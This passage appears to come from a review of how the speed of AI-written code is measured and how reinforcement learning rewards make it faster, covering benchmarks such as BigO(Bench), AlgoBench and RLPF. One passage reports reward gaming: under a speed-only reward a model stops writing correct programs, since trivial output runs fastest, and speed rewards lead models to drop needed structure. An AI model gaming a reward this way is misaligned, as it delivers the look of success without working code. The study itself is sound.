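Nearly two thirds of the tasks come from EffiBench, where GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the second solution. There was little reason to expect that solution to be faster, because Huang and colleagues had found that the model's programs took more than three times as long as the references. Excluding EffiBench barely changes the overall figure, with 38 of the remaining 538 solutions (7.1%) significantly faster. However, failing to find a speedup is less informative when there may not have been one.

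Le and colleagues write that they used the tests supplied with each benchmark, but for ENAMEL they appear to have used HumanEval's original tests. They count 164 ENAMEL tasks, which is the number in HumanEval, while ENAMEL has 142. They also state that the longest list in ENAMEL's tests for the problem about three numbers that sum to zero has six elements. That is true of HumanEval's original tests, but ENAMEL adds three levels of larger inputs.

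On ENAMEL's inputs, 34 of HumanEval's reference solutions were too slow, so in those tasks the expert's program was at least twice as fast on some input. Le and colleagues found a significant timing difference in only 11 ENAMEL tasks. They probably ran HumanEval's small correctness tests instead of ENAMEL's performance tests.

The same may have happened with EvalPerf. Le and colleagues describe one of its coding problems as having only small nested lists, although EvalPerf's generators produce much larger inputs. Elsewhere, they suggest that EvalPerf's computationally demanding inputs explain its higher rate of significant results, so it isn't clear which inputs they ran.

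Their treatment of failures could also hide real speedups. If any run exceeded 300 seconds, they recorded the task as not significant. On a list of 10,000 numbers, where the triple loop takes hours and the set program takes seconds, they would therefore record no improvement. They also recorded a task as not significant if the second solution failed tests that the reference passed.

"Not significant" covers slower programs too, because the test checked only whether the second solution was faster. In many of the 1,444 pairs that Le and colleagues describe as statistically indistinguishable, the supposedly faster solution was probably slower, or a run failed. If the solutions in each pair were equally fast, about 72 of the pairs should have passed a 5% test by chance, nearly all with small or medium effects. Only two of the significant results had effects that small.

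The 6.11% figure is therefore good evidence that small correctness tests can't separate a fast solution from a slow one, even with 30 runs and a proper statistical test. It doesn't show that ENAMEL's own tests have the same weakness. It also doesn't show that language models write code that runs as fast as people's, since the comparison is between two solutions supplied with each benchmark.

### With larger inputs

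Le and colleagues then had language models write ten stress tests for each task, using their repair loop to fix any that failed on the reference solution. They ran these tests on the 209 tasks where they had found a real change and on the 1,136 they hadn't read themselves. Of the 1,345 second solutions, 342 (25.4%) were significantly faster than the reference on tests written by GPT-4o, and 323 (24.0%) were on tests written by DeepSeek-V3.1.

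The tests revealed a speedup most often where people had written the faster solution. Among the 209 tasks, they did so in 13 or 14 of 18 from ENAMEL, 12 to 14 of 19 from EvalPerf, and 51 to 63 of 138 from EffiBench, depending on which model wrote the tests. This again suggests that many of GPT-3.5's programs weren't faster in the first place.

In one EffiBench task, for example, the goal is to find the longest stretch of a string with no repeated letters. The original test strings have at most 10 characters, while the new ones have up to a million. Both solutions are O(n), so the new tests exposed a constant-factor difference in speed. The 25% is therefore not a valid estimate of how many solutions have a better growth rate.

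The test generator sometimes tested the wrong function. In one task, the reference solution called a helper function, and the generated tests called the helper directly. The faster solution had no such helper, so every test failed and the task counted as showing no improvement.

Le and colleagues also tried STGEN, the generator from COFFE. Its tests revealed speedups in only 27 of the 1,345 tasks when DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote them and in 6 when GPT-4o did, which is surprisingly few for a method that deliberately produces large inputs. The 300-second rule may be part of the reason, because an input too large for the reference solution to finish in time would count against the generator. Le and colleagues' own tests had an advantage because their repair step corrects inputs that are likely to time out.

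### When the reference is the slow one

The stress tests also changed how generated code compared with the references. Le and colleagues had three models write a new program for each of the 1,538 tasks and counted how often it was significantly faster than the reference:

| Model | Supplied tests | Stress tests by DeepSeek-V3.1 | Stress tests by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 (9.8%) | 680 (44.2%) | 698 (45.4%) |
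| GPT-4o mini | 96 (6.2%) | 396 (25.7%) | 402 (26.1%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80 (5.2%) | 274 (17.8%) | 262 (17.0%) |

On EffiBench alone, Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat the reference solution in 445 to 454 of the 1,000 tasks, whereas GPT-4's code had taken three times as long as the same references. The two results are compatible because different models wrote the code and different tests timed it. But they show that comparing a program's runtime with that of one popular solution is an unreliable way to judge its efficiency against human code. If the reference is slow, a program can match its speed and still be a slow positive.

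The results don't show how often Claude's programs were slower than the references, because the remaining 55% of tasks include ties, slower programs, wrong answers and timeouts. Most of the problems are also old and public, so the model may have seen fast solutions to them in training. The same model's programs exceeded LeetCode's time limit on more than a third of the recent problems that Zhang and colleagues used.

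## How often generated code has a worse growth rate

The stress tests that Le and colleagues generated revealed a speedup in about a quarter of their tasks, but some of those speedups were only constant factors. A running-time ratio at a single input size isn't enough to distinguish a constant factor from a worse growth rate. For example, an O(n²) program might take twice as long as an O(n log n) reference solution on 1,000 items, and so would a program that is twice as slow at every size. On a million items, the O(n²) program would take 1,000 times as long as the reference.

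Checking whether generated code has a worse growth rate requires measuring how its running time grows with input size. *BigO(Bench)* (Chambon, Roziere and colleagues, 2025) provides a tool that does this for Python programs, and a benchmark based on it.

### Fitting a curve to running times

The tool starts from a program and one example input. For each problem, a language model first writes a short piece of code that splits the input text into separate arguments, such as a number and a list. After that, the process involves no language model:

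1. The tool enlarges the arguments, separately and together, up to about 3,000 times their original size.
2. It runs the program ten times on each input in an isolated environment and records running time and peak memory. It normally keeps the shortest time, because other activity on the machine can only add to it.
3. For each complexity class, such as n, n log n or n², it finds the multiplier that brings the curve closest to the measurements.
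4. It chooses the class with the smallest error, after adding a penalty for more complicated formulas.

Some made-up timings show how the last two steps work. Suppose a program takes 10, 20, 41, 82 and 166 milliseconds on lists of 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 items. To fit the formula t = c × n, with n in thousands, the tool looks for the c that minimises the sum of squared differences between the formula and the measured times. The answer is the sum of t × n divided by the sum of n², which is 3,526 / 341, or about 10.3. The other classes work in the same way:

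| Class | Best-fitting formula (milliseconds, n in thousands) | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|
| n | 10.3n | 1.5 |
| n log n | 0.76n log₂(1,000n) | 62 |
| n² | 0.69n² | 2,826 |
| n + n² | 10.1n + 0.016n² | 0.2 |

The running time roughly doubles when the list length does, so the program is almost certainly linear. The last formula has the smallest error because its extra term lets it fit the noise. Choosing that formula would label the program O(n²), although the extra term contributes only 4 of the 166 milliseconds at the largest size. The penalty helps prevent this mistake, as does a rule that drops terms with a negligible contribution. On a test set of 640 solutions, turning off the penalty changed about 11% of the labels, and turning off the other rule changed about 21%.

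Some classes are hard to tell apart even with these safeguards. Between 8,000 and 16,000 items, a linear program's time doubles and an O(n log n) program's time grows by a factor of 2.15, so a timing error of a few percent can lead to the wrong label. Large inputs help more than repeated runs. Chambon and colleagues found that 97% of the labels stayed the same when they ran each input once instead of ten times, but only 41% did when they enlarged inputs by at most 32 times.

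Human reviewers agreed with the tool's time label for 84% of 125 solutions and with its memory label for 82% of another 125. The tool can also label a program too favourably if none of the enlarged inputs triggers the program's worst case. For example, someone who knows how Python stores sets can choose numbers that make lookups very slow, but a tool that enlarges inputs at random will never find them.

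Running the program can also reveal a growth rate that is easy to misjudge from the code. In Python, the time to build a string one letter at a time in a loop usually grows linearly, though the loop looks quadratic, because Python can extend the string in place. If the program keeps a second reference to the string, Python has to copy it at each step, and the time grows quadratically.

### Three tasks and three scores

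Chambon and colleagues labelled 1,190,250 human solutions to 3,105 problems from CodeContests. For their time-complexity tests, they kept 311 problems whose human solutions fall into more than one complexity class. These give 640 combinations of problem and class, about two per problem.

In the prediction task, a model reads a human solution and predicts its complexity. In the generation task, it writes a program in the complexity class given in the prompt. The ranking task also requires the program to be as fast as possible within that class, and compares the multiplier of the program's fitted curve with those of human solutions in the same class.

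Since that multiplier is the constant factor, the ranking task separates the two kinds of slowness. On the combinations where six of the stronger models all produced at least one valid program, each model's best program out of 20 had a lower multiplier than 71% to 80% of the human solutions on average. Taking the best of 20 gives the models an advantage, but there is no sign here that their constant factors are a serious problem.

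Each task has several scores. Pass is the average success rate over all of a problem's classes, Best counts only the fastest class found among the human solutions, and All requires success in every class. In the generation task, a program succeeds if it passes the correctness tests and the tool puts it in the requested class.

### Why a score of 4.8% doesn't mean 95% of programs are slow

A 70-billion-parameter version of Llama trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 wrote correct programs 70.1% of the time but scored only 4.8% on All@1, which is All with a single attempt per class. The highest All@1 for time was 6.5%, from Qwen3 32B.

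To succeed on All, a model must write slow programs on request as well as fast ones, so the 4.8% score does not mean that about 95% of the programs are slow. A model that always wrote a correct program in the fastest class would score 100% on Best and 0% on All, because every problem in the test set has at least two classes.

One task gives a list of n segments of a number line and asks which one to remove so that the others overlap as much as possible. The prompt asked for an O(n log n) program, the running time of a solution that sorts the endpoints. The Llama model instead went through the list in both directions, recording the largest left endpoint and the smallest right endpoint so far, and used these records to work out the overlap without each segment. Its program was correct but failed the task because it ran in O(n) time, faster than the prompt asked for.

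The same model succeeded on 46.5% of requests for the fastest class and 12.1% of requests for a slower one. Multiplying the two gives 5.6%, close to its All@1 score. When models failed a request for a slower class, 61% to 94% of their programs, depending on the model, were in a faster class than requested, and only 0.4% to 12% were in a slower one. Chambon and colleagues point out that a model could meet such a request by adding a useless sort to a fast program. Failing to do so is a weakness in following instructions, but it doesn't produce slow code.

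### The drop when only the best class counts

Best@1 measures much more directly how often generated code has a worse growth rate. Qwen3 32B's programs were correct 70.0% of the time, but both correct and in the best class only 43.5% of the time. About 38% of its correct programs were therefore outside the best class (1 − 43.5/70.0).

| Model | Correct | Correct and in the best class | Share of correct programs outside the best class |
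|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Nemotron-Ultra 253B | 80.0% | 51.8% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Llama 70B | 70.1% | 46.5% | 34% |
| Qwen3 32B | 70.0% | 43.5% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 51.0% | 30.2% | 41% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61.7% | 31.8% | 48% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 59.3% | 27.0% | 54% |

The first column covers requests for every class and the second covers only requests for the best one, but this makes little difference. On requests for the best class alone, Qwen3 32B's programs were correct about 70.3% of the time. The results for memory are similar, with Qwen3 32B falling from 65.9% to 39.6% and Nemotron-Ultra from 77.7% to 45.3%.

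Measurement error probably makes the figures in the last column too high. The tool put 62% of Qwen3's correct programs in the best class. If it mislabels 16% of the programs that are really in that class, and never puts a slower program there, the true share is 74%, which leaves 26% outside. The same adjustment lowers the figures for the other reasoning models in the table to 21% and 23%. If the tool also missed some programs' worst cases, the true shares outside the best class would be higher than these adjusted figures.

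The share of programs with a worse growth rate also depends on the choice of problems. Chambon and colleagues kept only problems for which the tests had accepted human solutions with several different growth rates, so a slower program could pass on every one of them. The share would probably be lower in a random set of contest problems, because for many of them all the accepted solutions have the same growth rate.

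A program outside the best class is not necessarily a slow positive, because BigO(Bench) ignores contest limits and has models assume that inputs can grow indefinitely. In early trials that kept the limits in the prompt, some models treated any program with bounded input as running in constant time, and some wrote code that handled only the finite set of allowed inputs.

### How much the prompt matters

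The generation task names the class it wants, which ordinary users rarely do. As a baseline, Chambon and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B the same problems without naming a class. Of its programs, 30.3% were correct and 19.0% were both correct and in the best class, so 37% of the correct programs were outside that class. When the prompt named the class, the figures were 29.6% and 20.3%, so 31% of the correct programs were outside it. Not knowing which class to aim for therefore explains only a minority of the model's slower programs.

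*Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026) tested a general one-line instruction in the prompt, which asked models to optimise the time complexity of their algorithm. On 200 problems, this substantially reduced the number of unsuccessful Java programs for every model, especially on medium and hard problems. These failures include wrong answers as well as slow programs, so the result doesn't show how many programs had a different growth rate. Similar prompts barely changed the efficiency scores of the 2024 models that Qiu and colleagues tested.

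In the BigO(Bench) table, the reasoning models have the smallest shares of code outside the best complexity class. *Holistic Evaluation of State-of-the-Art LLMs for Code Generation* (2025) reports a similar result for time-limit failures. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, had them least often and Llama 3.3 most often in every programming language tested.

### Newer models and harder problems

The 14 models in BigO(Bench) date from 2025 or earlier. *AlgoBench* (Song, Cai and Zhao, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 along with older models. It started with 300 contest problems and changed them so that the original solutions no longer worked. For example, raising the largest input from 2,000 to 200,000 items takes an O(n²) program from 4 million steps to 40 billion. Other changes alter the problem's goal or add updates to data that used to be fixed.

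Their time score, OptT, is the share of programs that are correct and have the required growth rate. They estimate growth by fitting T(n) = c nᵅ (log n)ᵞ to running times on four input sizes, and reject a program if α exceeds its target by more than 0.15. They also analyse the code's loops and check that the program uses the expected algorithm.

Song and colleagues compare OptT with pass@5, the chance that at least one of five programs passes the tests. The gap was 9.1 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 26.7 for GPT-5.4. They conclude that even recent models write programs that pass the tests but don't meet the required complexity.

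The gap between pass@5 and OptT can be large even when no program is slow, though. A model that solves each problem in half its attempts, always with an efficient program, would have a pass@5 of 97% and an OptT of 50%, a gap of 47 points. Since pass@5 can't be lower than pass@1, the gap is an upper limit on the share of attempts that pass with the wrong complexity. That share is therefore at most 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 26.7% for GPT-5.4.

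Even these may not all be slow. On one problem about choosing items to fill a bag with limited capacity, every sampled program passed the tests using a shortcut that takes the items with the most value per unit of weight. That shortcut is fast but sometimes wrong, so the programs are false positives. The two newest models also had only 52 problems each, so the difference between them is less certain.

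*AlgoSkill* (Song, Cai and Zhao, 2026), by the same researchers, found much lower rates on unmodified contest problems. The researchers gave models 275 problems from Codeforces, AtCoder and LeetCode's hard category, and an automated judge checked whether the solutions had optimal time complexity. With a plain prompt, 15 of the 175 Claude Haiku solutions that the judge could classify had a worse growth rate than the optimum (8.6%), as did 7 of the 127 from GPT-4o (5.5%).

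GPT-4o therefore has a rate of 5.5% here and 41% in BigO(Bench). The judge might have been too lenient, and it gave no clear verdict on many problems. But most of the difference could come from the problems. Hard contest problems usually have limits that rule out slower algorithms, and the prompt includes those limits. BigO(Bench) removes the limits and selects problems that people have solved in several ways.

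### A range for each reference

How often generated code has a worse growth rate also depends on what it is compared with, which could be a typical human solution, the best human solution or the theoretical optimum.

None of these studies directly compares the growth rate of generated programs with that of a typical human solution. The LeetCode percentiles that Zhang and colleagues collected give only a weak limit. GPT-5.2's accepted Python programs were faster than 68% of human submissions on average. If a program with a worse growth rate than the typical submission always ranks in the slower half, anywhere from 0% to 64% of GPT-5.2's accepted programs could have a worse growth rate, because a higher share would bring the average below 68%.

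Among the reasoning models in the BigO(Bench) table, about 21% to 38% of correct programs have a worse growth rate than the best class among human solutions. The lower figure allows for measurement error, and both figures cover only problems where a slower solution is possible. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (Chambon, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) later made a different comparison with human code, using a model trained to write faster programs. That model found complexity-class improvements in 13% of cases, compared with 22% for the fastest human submissions.

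On hard contest problems, 5% to 9% of the GPT-4o and Claude Haiku solutions that the judge could classify had a worse growth rate than the theoretical optimum. On AlgoBench's modified problems, the share was 0% to 27% of all attempts for GPT-5.4 and 0% to 9% for Claude Opus 4.5. ENAMEL's 20 algorithm-design problems suggest a larger gap for models from 2024, but its score also penalises constant factors and can't be converted into a share of programs with a worse growth rate.

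The theoretical optimum is the strictest of the three references, since no human solution can have a better growth rate. Yet comparisons with it produced the lowest measured rates of inefficient code, so the choice of problems and the method of judging must affect the results at least as much as the reference does.

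## Training experiments that reward speed

A test-based reward gives a model no reason to prefer the faster of two correct programs, so training with one can fail to make its programs faster. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 32B on contest problems with such a reward. Between training steps 1,000 and 10,000, the share of its programs that were correct rose from 49.2% to 54.8%, but the share that were both correct and fast enough to rank in the faster half of human solutions fell from 22.2% to 21.1%.

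Four projects from 2025 and 2026 included speed or memory use in the reward. All four used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which has a model write a group of programs for one problem and compares each program's reward with the group's average. Training then makes the above-average programs more likely and the below-average ones less likely. If every program in a group gets the same reward, the model learns nothing from that problem.

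### Separate tests for correctness and speed

Chambon and colleagues took their problems from CodeContests, a collection the AlphaCode team built. On its original tests, correct human solutions took 0.088 seconds on average, and 95% of runs finished within 0.145 seconds. A 50-millisecond delay from a busy machine would make up more than a third of the measured time for an average run. Chambon's team counted a problem as usable for timing only if the running times of its correct human solutions varied by at least about 30% of the typical time. At most 3.8% of problems qualified with the original tests.

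The team rebuilt the collection as DMC-Optim, which adds two sets of tests to each problem. The correctness tests use small inputs and edge cases. The optimisation tests include inputs near the problem's size limits, so that efficient and inefficient programs take noticeably different times. For both sets, a language model wrote programs that generate inputs, and the team kept the inputs only if at least two verified human solutions gave identical outputs. A program counts as wrong if it gives a wrong output on either set, but not if it only runs out of time on an optimisation test, so the team could measure correctness and speed separately.

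With the optimisation tests, 48.2% of problems qualified. Cleaning had cut the original 12,275 problems to 2,723, and 1,302 of those were usable for timing. The team trained on 1,000 of the usable problems and tested on the other 302. On the cleaned problems that were not usable, correct solutions run at similar speeds even on large inputs. EvalPerf lost a similar share of its problems for the same reason.

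Larger inputs alone didn't solve the noise problem. When the team timed programs on the same machines that ran the training, an unchanged program's rank among human solutions shifted by an average of 41.2 percentage points when it was timed again. A program could seem faster than 80% of human solutions in one run and slower than most of them in the next. The team therefore sent programs to a separate group of machines that ran each one in isolation. The speed of those machines still drifted over time, so the team applied a linear correction, which raised the rank correlation between old and new timings from 0.54 to 0.96, where 1 means identical rankings.

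### Before, during and after the run

Chambon and colleagues sorted the ways of rewarding speed by when they take effect:

- Before the run, the reward can select the tests. One setting keeps only the optimisation tests that human solutions finish within 2 seconds on average. A program may exceed the time limit on at most a tenth of them.
- During the run, the reward can impose a time limit on each test. The limit can be fixed, such as half a second, or based on how long human solutions took on that test.
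- After the run, the reward can rank the program against human solutions. If a program's time puts it in the top 10% on one test, the top 20% on another and the top 45% on a third, its average is 25%, which satisfies a rule that it must be in the top 30%.

In the main version of each, a program earns 1 if it is correct and fast enough, and −1 otherwise.

Each training run needed at least eight machines with eight GPUs each for about a day, so the team first tested the rewards without training a model. They used each reward to score recorded human solutions of varying quality and checked whether better solutions scored higher. This ruled out settings that rewarded almost nothing or almost everything.

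The table shows results for the smallest model, Qwen 2.5 7B, on the 302 test problems. The last two columns count only correct programs whose speed would rank in the top 50% and top 30% of human solutions, respectively.

| Reward | Correct | In the faster half | In the fastest 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only, original tests | 43.5% | 18.0% | 7.7% |
| Correctness only, new tests | 46.9% | 20.6% | 9.3% |
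| Correctness plus running time, original tests | 44.9% | 18.9% | 8.3% |
| Correctness plus running time, optimisation tests | 43.1% | 21.7% | 10.9% |
| Selecting tests, 2-second cut-off | 46.9% | 29.2% | 17.4% |
| Time limit of 0.5 seconds | 47.3% | 29.4% | 17.5% |
| Ranking, top 30% | 46.2% | 31.3% | 19.1% |

Adding running time to the reward, so that faster correct programs scored higher, barely helped. With the original tests, it raised the share of programs in the faster half by less than one point. With the optimisation tests, it did only about one point better than rewarding correctness alone on those tests, and fewer programs were correct.

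Selecting tests, limiting time and ranking all worked far better, but only with suitable settings. When the cut-off for selecting tests was 0.1 seconds instead of 2, only quick tests remained, and the share of programs in the faster half was 20.2%, no better than with a correctness reward. Time limits set at a percentile of the human times on each test were too strict. Halfway through training, only 31.0% to 35.5% of programs were correct with these limits, compared with 40.9% for the ranking reward. A looser limit worked well, allowing as much time on each test as the slowest of the best 80% of human solutions had taken. With it, 45.0% of programs were correct by the end of training, and 29.3% were also in the faster half.

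### Results for larger models

The ranking reward also worked for CWM 32B, an open coding model from Meta:

| Reward for CWM 32B | Correct | In the faster half | In the fastest 30% | In the fastest 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only, original tests | 69.8% | 30.7% | 13.7% | 3.3% |
| Correctness only, new tests | 71.5% | 35.6% | 17.1% | 4.7% |
| Ranking, top 30% | 70.2% | 50.4% | 30.9% | 9.8% |

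The share of programs that were both correct and in the faster half rose from 30.7% to 50.4%. Better tests alone account for 4.9 points of this 19.7-point gain, and the ranking reward accounts for the other 14.8. Chambon and colleagues estimate that chance differences between training runs could shift such a comparison by about 2 points, so the gain is much too large to be due to chance. The differences in correctness are small enough to be due to chance.

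Dividing the columns gives the share of correct programs that were in the faster half of correct human solutions. With the original reward, this share was about 44% for CWM, so its correct programs were a little slower than typical human code. With the ranking reward, it was 72%. The comparison covers only problems where speed varies.

The results were less clear-cut on LiveCodeBench, whose problems come from outside the training collection. When the team compared typical correct programs for the same problem, the one from the ranking-trained CWM was faster 82.9% of the time, excluding ties. But its pass@1 was 53.9%, compared with 56.4% for the model trained on the original tests. On hard problems, the figures were 25.8% and 29.8%. Training on the new tests without a speed reward lowered overall pass@1 to 55.2%, so the speed reward accounts for only about half of the overall drop. LiveCodeBench's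 tests are short and the team applied no time limit, so slow programs were not penalized.

### How to combine speed with correctness

A correctness gate is a rule that gives credit for speed only to programs that pass every correctness test. Chambon and colleagues tested rewards with and without a gate on Qwen 2.5 7B, using the ranking method to measure speed:

| Reward | Correct | In the faster half |
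|---|---|---|
| 1 if correct and fast enough, −1 otherwise | 46.2% | 31.3% |
| −1 if wrong, a middle value if correct but slow, 1 if correct and fast | 47.6% | 29.8% |
| −1 if wrong, a sliding scale from 0 to 1 for speed if correct | 47.6% | 24.3% |
| Separate credit for correctness and speed, added together | 35.8% | 25.4% |
| Speed only | 0.0% | 0.0% |

When the reward measured only speed, the model stopped writing correct programs altogether, since a program that prints anything and stops is very fast. A reward that added separate credits for correctness and speed gave wrong programs some credit for being fast, and the share of correct programs fell by about ten percentage points. The larger CWM 32B lost only about two points with the same reward, so adding the credits may do the most harm to models that still get most problems wrong.

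The sliding-scale reward carries more information than a pass-or-fail reward, but it produced slower programs. The team thinks this is because every timing error changes a sliding-scale reward, while a pass-or-fail reward changes only when an error moves the measured time across the threshold.

The first reward in the table gives a slow correct program the same score as a wrong one. Few programs receive any reward at the start, and in some early runs, all the programs in 40% to 50% of groups received the same reward, so the model learned nothing from those groups. The team then generated more programs per problem and used larger training batches, which raised the share of programs in the faster half by up to 35% in relative terms. They also discarded programs generated more than 30 training steps earlier, because the speed of the timing machines might have changed since then.

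They also changed the GRPO formula, which usually subtracts the group's average reward from a program's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose one of 16 programs gets a reward of 1 because of a lucky timing measurement, and the other 15 get −1. The average is −0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.48, so the lucky program gets a weight of 1.875 / 0.48, or about 3.9. In a group with eight successes, each success gets a weight of only 1. They dropped the division, which lowers the lucky program's weight to about 1.9 and leaves the weight of each of the eight successes at 1.

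### What the trained model does differently

To find out why the ranking-trained CWM wrote faster programs, Chambon and colleagues compared its fastest correct program out of 20 with the fastest correct program out of 20 from the same model trained only for correctness. On 224 of the 302 test problems, both models had a correct program and the two programs clearly differed in speed. The ranking-trained model's program was faster on 200 of those. GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, then read each pair and classified the reason for the difference. The team accepted its classification for 174 pairs.

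The ranking-trained model won 47% of these pairs by reading input and writing output more efficiently, 34% through constant-factor changes such as stopping a loop early, and 13% with a better growth rate. The fastest human solutions had a better growth rate than the correctness-trained model's programs in 22% of pairs, so the ranking-trained model found such improvements a little over half as often as the best humans did. In a direct comparison, the fastest human solutions beat the ranking-trained model's programs with a better growth rate in 16% of pairs, and the model's programs beat the human solutions this way in 7%.

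Faster input handling can move a program into the top half of a ranking, but it will seldom make an O(n²) program fast enough for an input that needs O(n log n). Many of the gains in the earlier tables could therefore come from programs that were already fast enough. The comparison uses each model's best program out of 20, though, so it doesn't show how often a single attempt had a better time complexity.

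The classifications are also uncertain. GPT-OSS correctly identified the faster program only 68% of the time, and the team discarded pairs where it was right in fewer than three of ten tries, which could have removed subtler improvements. In a manual check of the remaining pairs, 94.8% of the growth-rate labels were correct.

The speed reward also tended to make the models leave out class wrappers and other structure that takes time to run but that a program needs to work with a testing tool or other code.

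### RLPF: rewarding progress towards an expert's time

The ranking reward needs many human solutions for each problem. *RLPF* (reinforcement learning from performance feedback; Jing, Cui and colleagues, 2026) needs only two: an ordinary baseline and a fast solution by an expert. Its benchmark, PerfCodeBench, has 1,854 tasks in C, C++, CUDA (a language for graphics processors), Go, Java and Python. The prompt contains the baseline program and an instruction to make it as fast as possible without changing what it does.

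The reward for a correct program depends on how much of the gap between the baseline and the expert it closes:

g = (T_baseline − T_program) / (T_baseline − T_expert), limited to between 0 and 1

reward = max(0.15, g + 0.16 × F + 0.10 × E)

F is 1 if the program is faster than the baseline and 0 otherwise. E is 1 if the program is at least as fast as the expert's and 0 otherwise. A failed program earns a small reward that depends on how far it got. Suppose the baseline takes 10 seconds and the expert's program takes 2:

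| Outcome | Share of the gap closed | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No program in the response | none | −0.05 |
| Program doesn't compile | none | 0 |
| Program crashes | none | 0.05 |
| Wrong answer | none | 0.10 |
| Correct, 12 seconds | 0 | 0.15 |
| Correct, 9 seconds | 0.125 | 0.285 |
| Correct, 4 seconds | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| Correct, 2 seconds | 1 | 1.26 |

The 4-second program closes (10 − 4) / (10 − 2) = 0.75 of the gap and earns another 0.16 for beating the baseline. With the floor of 0.15, even the slowest correct program earns more than a wrong one. The graded rewards for failures let GRPO compare the programs in a group when none is correct, a problem that Chambon and colleagues also faced.

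The formula measures time saved, so it is lenient when the expert's program is much faster than the baseline. If the baseline takes 2 seconds and the expert's program takes 0.01, a program that takes 0.1 seconds closes about 95% of the gap and earns a reward of 1.15, although it is ten times slower than the expert's. This leniency does little harm when the goal is to catch programs whose running time grows too quickly with input size, because a program that scores this high has eliminated nearly all of the baseline's running time.

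### Results and ablations

Jing and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on 1,413 tasks and tested it on 306 from different task families. They also trained it with simpler rewards, and with versions of RLPF that each lacked one part:

| Reward | Correct | Faster than baseline | As fast as expert | Average gap closed | Share of correct programs not faster than baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 11.1% | 8.2% | 5.6% | 8.1% | 26% |
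| Correctness only | 50.0% | 31.7% | 16.3% | 29.0% | 37% |
| Running time only | 37.9% | 31.7% | 17.6% | 24.7% | 16% |
| RLPF | 54.6% | 46.4% | 25.8% | 38.6% | 15% |
| RLPF without the 0.16 bonus | 40.5% | 32.0% | 18.3% | 25.4% | 21% |
| RLPF without the 0.10 bonus | 39.9% | 31.0% | 19.6% | 25.1% | 22% |
| RLPF without graded rewards for failures | 39.5% | 31.0% | 19.0% | 24.2% | 21% |

With the correctness-only reward, the model solved 153 tasks, but in 56 of them its program was no faster than the one in the prompt, even though the prompt asked for speed. With RLPF, it solved 167 tasks, and in 25 of them its program was no faster. The reward based only on running time produced few slow programs but also fewer correct ones.

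The last three rows probably don't measure each part's value reliably. Removing the 0.10 bonus, which affects only programs as fast as the expert's, lowered the share of correct programs by about 15 points, to well below the share for the correctness-only reward. Removing either of the other two parts had nearly the same effect. All the variants used the same random seed, so differences between runs may explain much of this, and the team concedes that the results can't establish that every part is necessary. RLPF's lead of 4.6 points in correctness over the correctness-only reward may also be due to chance. The last column is more consistent. With every reward that included speed, 15% to 22% of correct programs were no faster than the baseline, compared with 37% for the correctness-only reward.

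A program can also count as "faster than baseline" when it is only slightly faster. Of the 142 programs that beat the baseline, 27 were less than 5% faster. In one family of 19 tasks on looking up values in sorted intervals, the trained model solved every task and beat the baseline on 18, but closed only 1% of the gap on average. The gains were large elsewhere, and the median speedup over all 142 programs was 4.77.

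Expert solutions are expensive to write, so the team also tried using correct programs by GPT-5.4 as the fast references. The results were only slightly worse, with 50.3% of programs correct and 36.5% of the gap closed. On EffiBench-X, which the team didn't use in training, the RLPF-trained model's programs were 3.9% faster than the untrained model's on problems both solved.

### Afterburner: rewarding improvements on an earlier program

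In *Afterburner*, Du, Luu and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen 2.5 3B, to improve programs over several rounds. In each round, the model receives the problem, its current program, the test result, and the program's time and memory use. It then writes a new version, and the system keeps the better of the two.

The reward adds three parts:

reward = 0.2 × format + 0.5 × correctness + 0.3 × speed

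The format score is 1 if the response has the required layout and −1 if it doesn't. The correctness score is 1 for fixing a failing program, 0.5 for keeping a working program correct, −0.5 for leaving a failing program broken, and −1 for breaking a working one. The speed score is the tanh of the relative improvement in running time, which keeps the value between −1 and 1. When the goal is to save memory, the same formula uses memory instead of time.

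If the model cuts a working program from 4 seconds to 1, the relative improvement is 0.75 and tanh(0.75) is 0.64, so the reward is 0.2 + 0.25 + 0.19 = 0.64. If the new version fails the tests, the speed part is zero and the reward is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3. The formula resembles the additive reward that lowered correctness in the Meta experiments, but it gives wrong programs no credit for speed.

The team tested the model on Venus, a benchmark of LeetCode problems with 300 Python test problems and an average of 106.6 human solutions per Python problem. Over ten rounds, the share of problems solved rose from 47% to 62%. On average, the final programs ran faster than 45% of human solutions. A version that learned by imitating pairs of slow and fast programs stopped improving early. It solved 49% of problems, and its programs ran faster than 27% of human solutions on average. The 62% isn't comparable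 with an ordinary pass@1, because the model could fix its mistakes after seeing test results.

Training also produced more very slow programs. On 300 problems, the untrained model wrote 1 program (0.33%) that was correct but slower than every human solution, while the trained model wrote 22 (7.33%).

The trained model solved more than twice as many problems as the untrained model, so some increase in the number of programs slower than every human solution is expected. But the share of correct programs that were this slow also rose, from about 1% to 12%. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 89% of the problems without writing any programs this slow. The trained model also wrote 24 programs faster than every human solution, compared with 2 for the untrained model, so its programs became more extreme in both directions. Du and colleagues describe this as a trade-off of exploring more varied solutions.

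The reward may also contribute. Fixing a failing program adds 0.5 for correctness, while speed adds at most 0.23. A model can therefore earn a high reward by turning a failing program into a correct but slow one. The experiments don't test this explanation.

### CoRe-Code: rewarding low memory use

Dou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *CoRe-Code*, trained two models to work together, a planner that outlines an algorithm and a coder that turns the outline into a program. The coder's reward includes a bonus for using little memory:

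memory reward = exp(−|M − M_best|) if the program passes every test, and 0 otherwise

M is the program's memory use, and M_best is the lowest memory use among the correct programs in the same group, so the method needs no human solutions. If three of the coder's five programs are correct and use 10, 12 and 30 units of memory, their bonuses are 1, 0.14 and practically zero.

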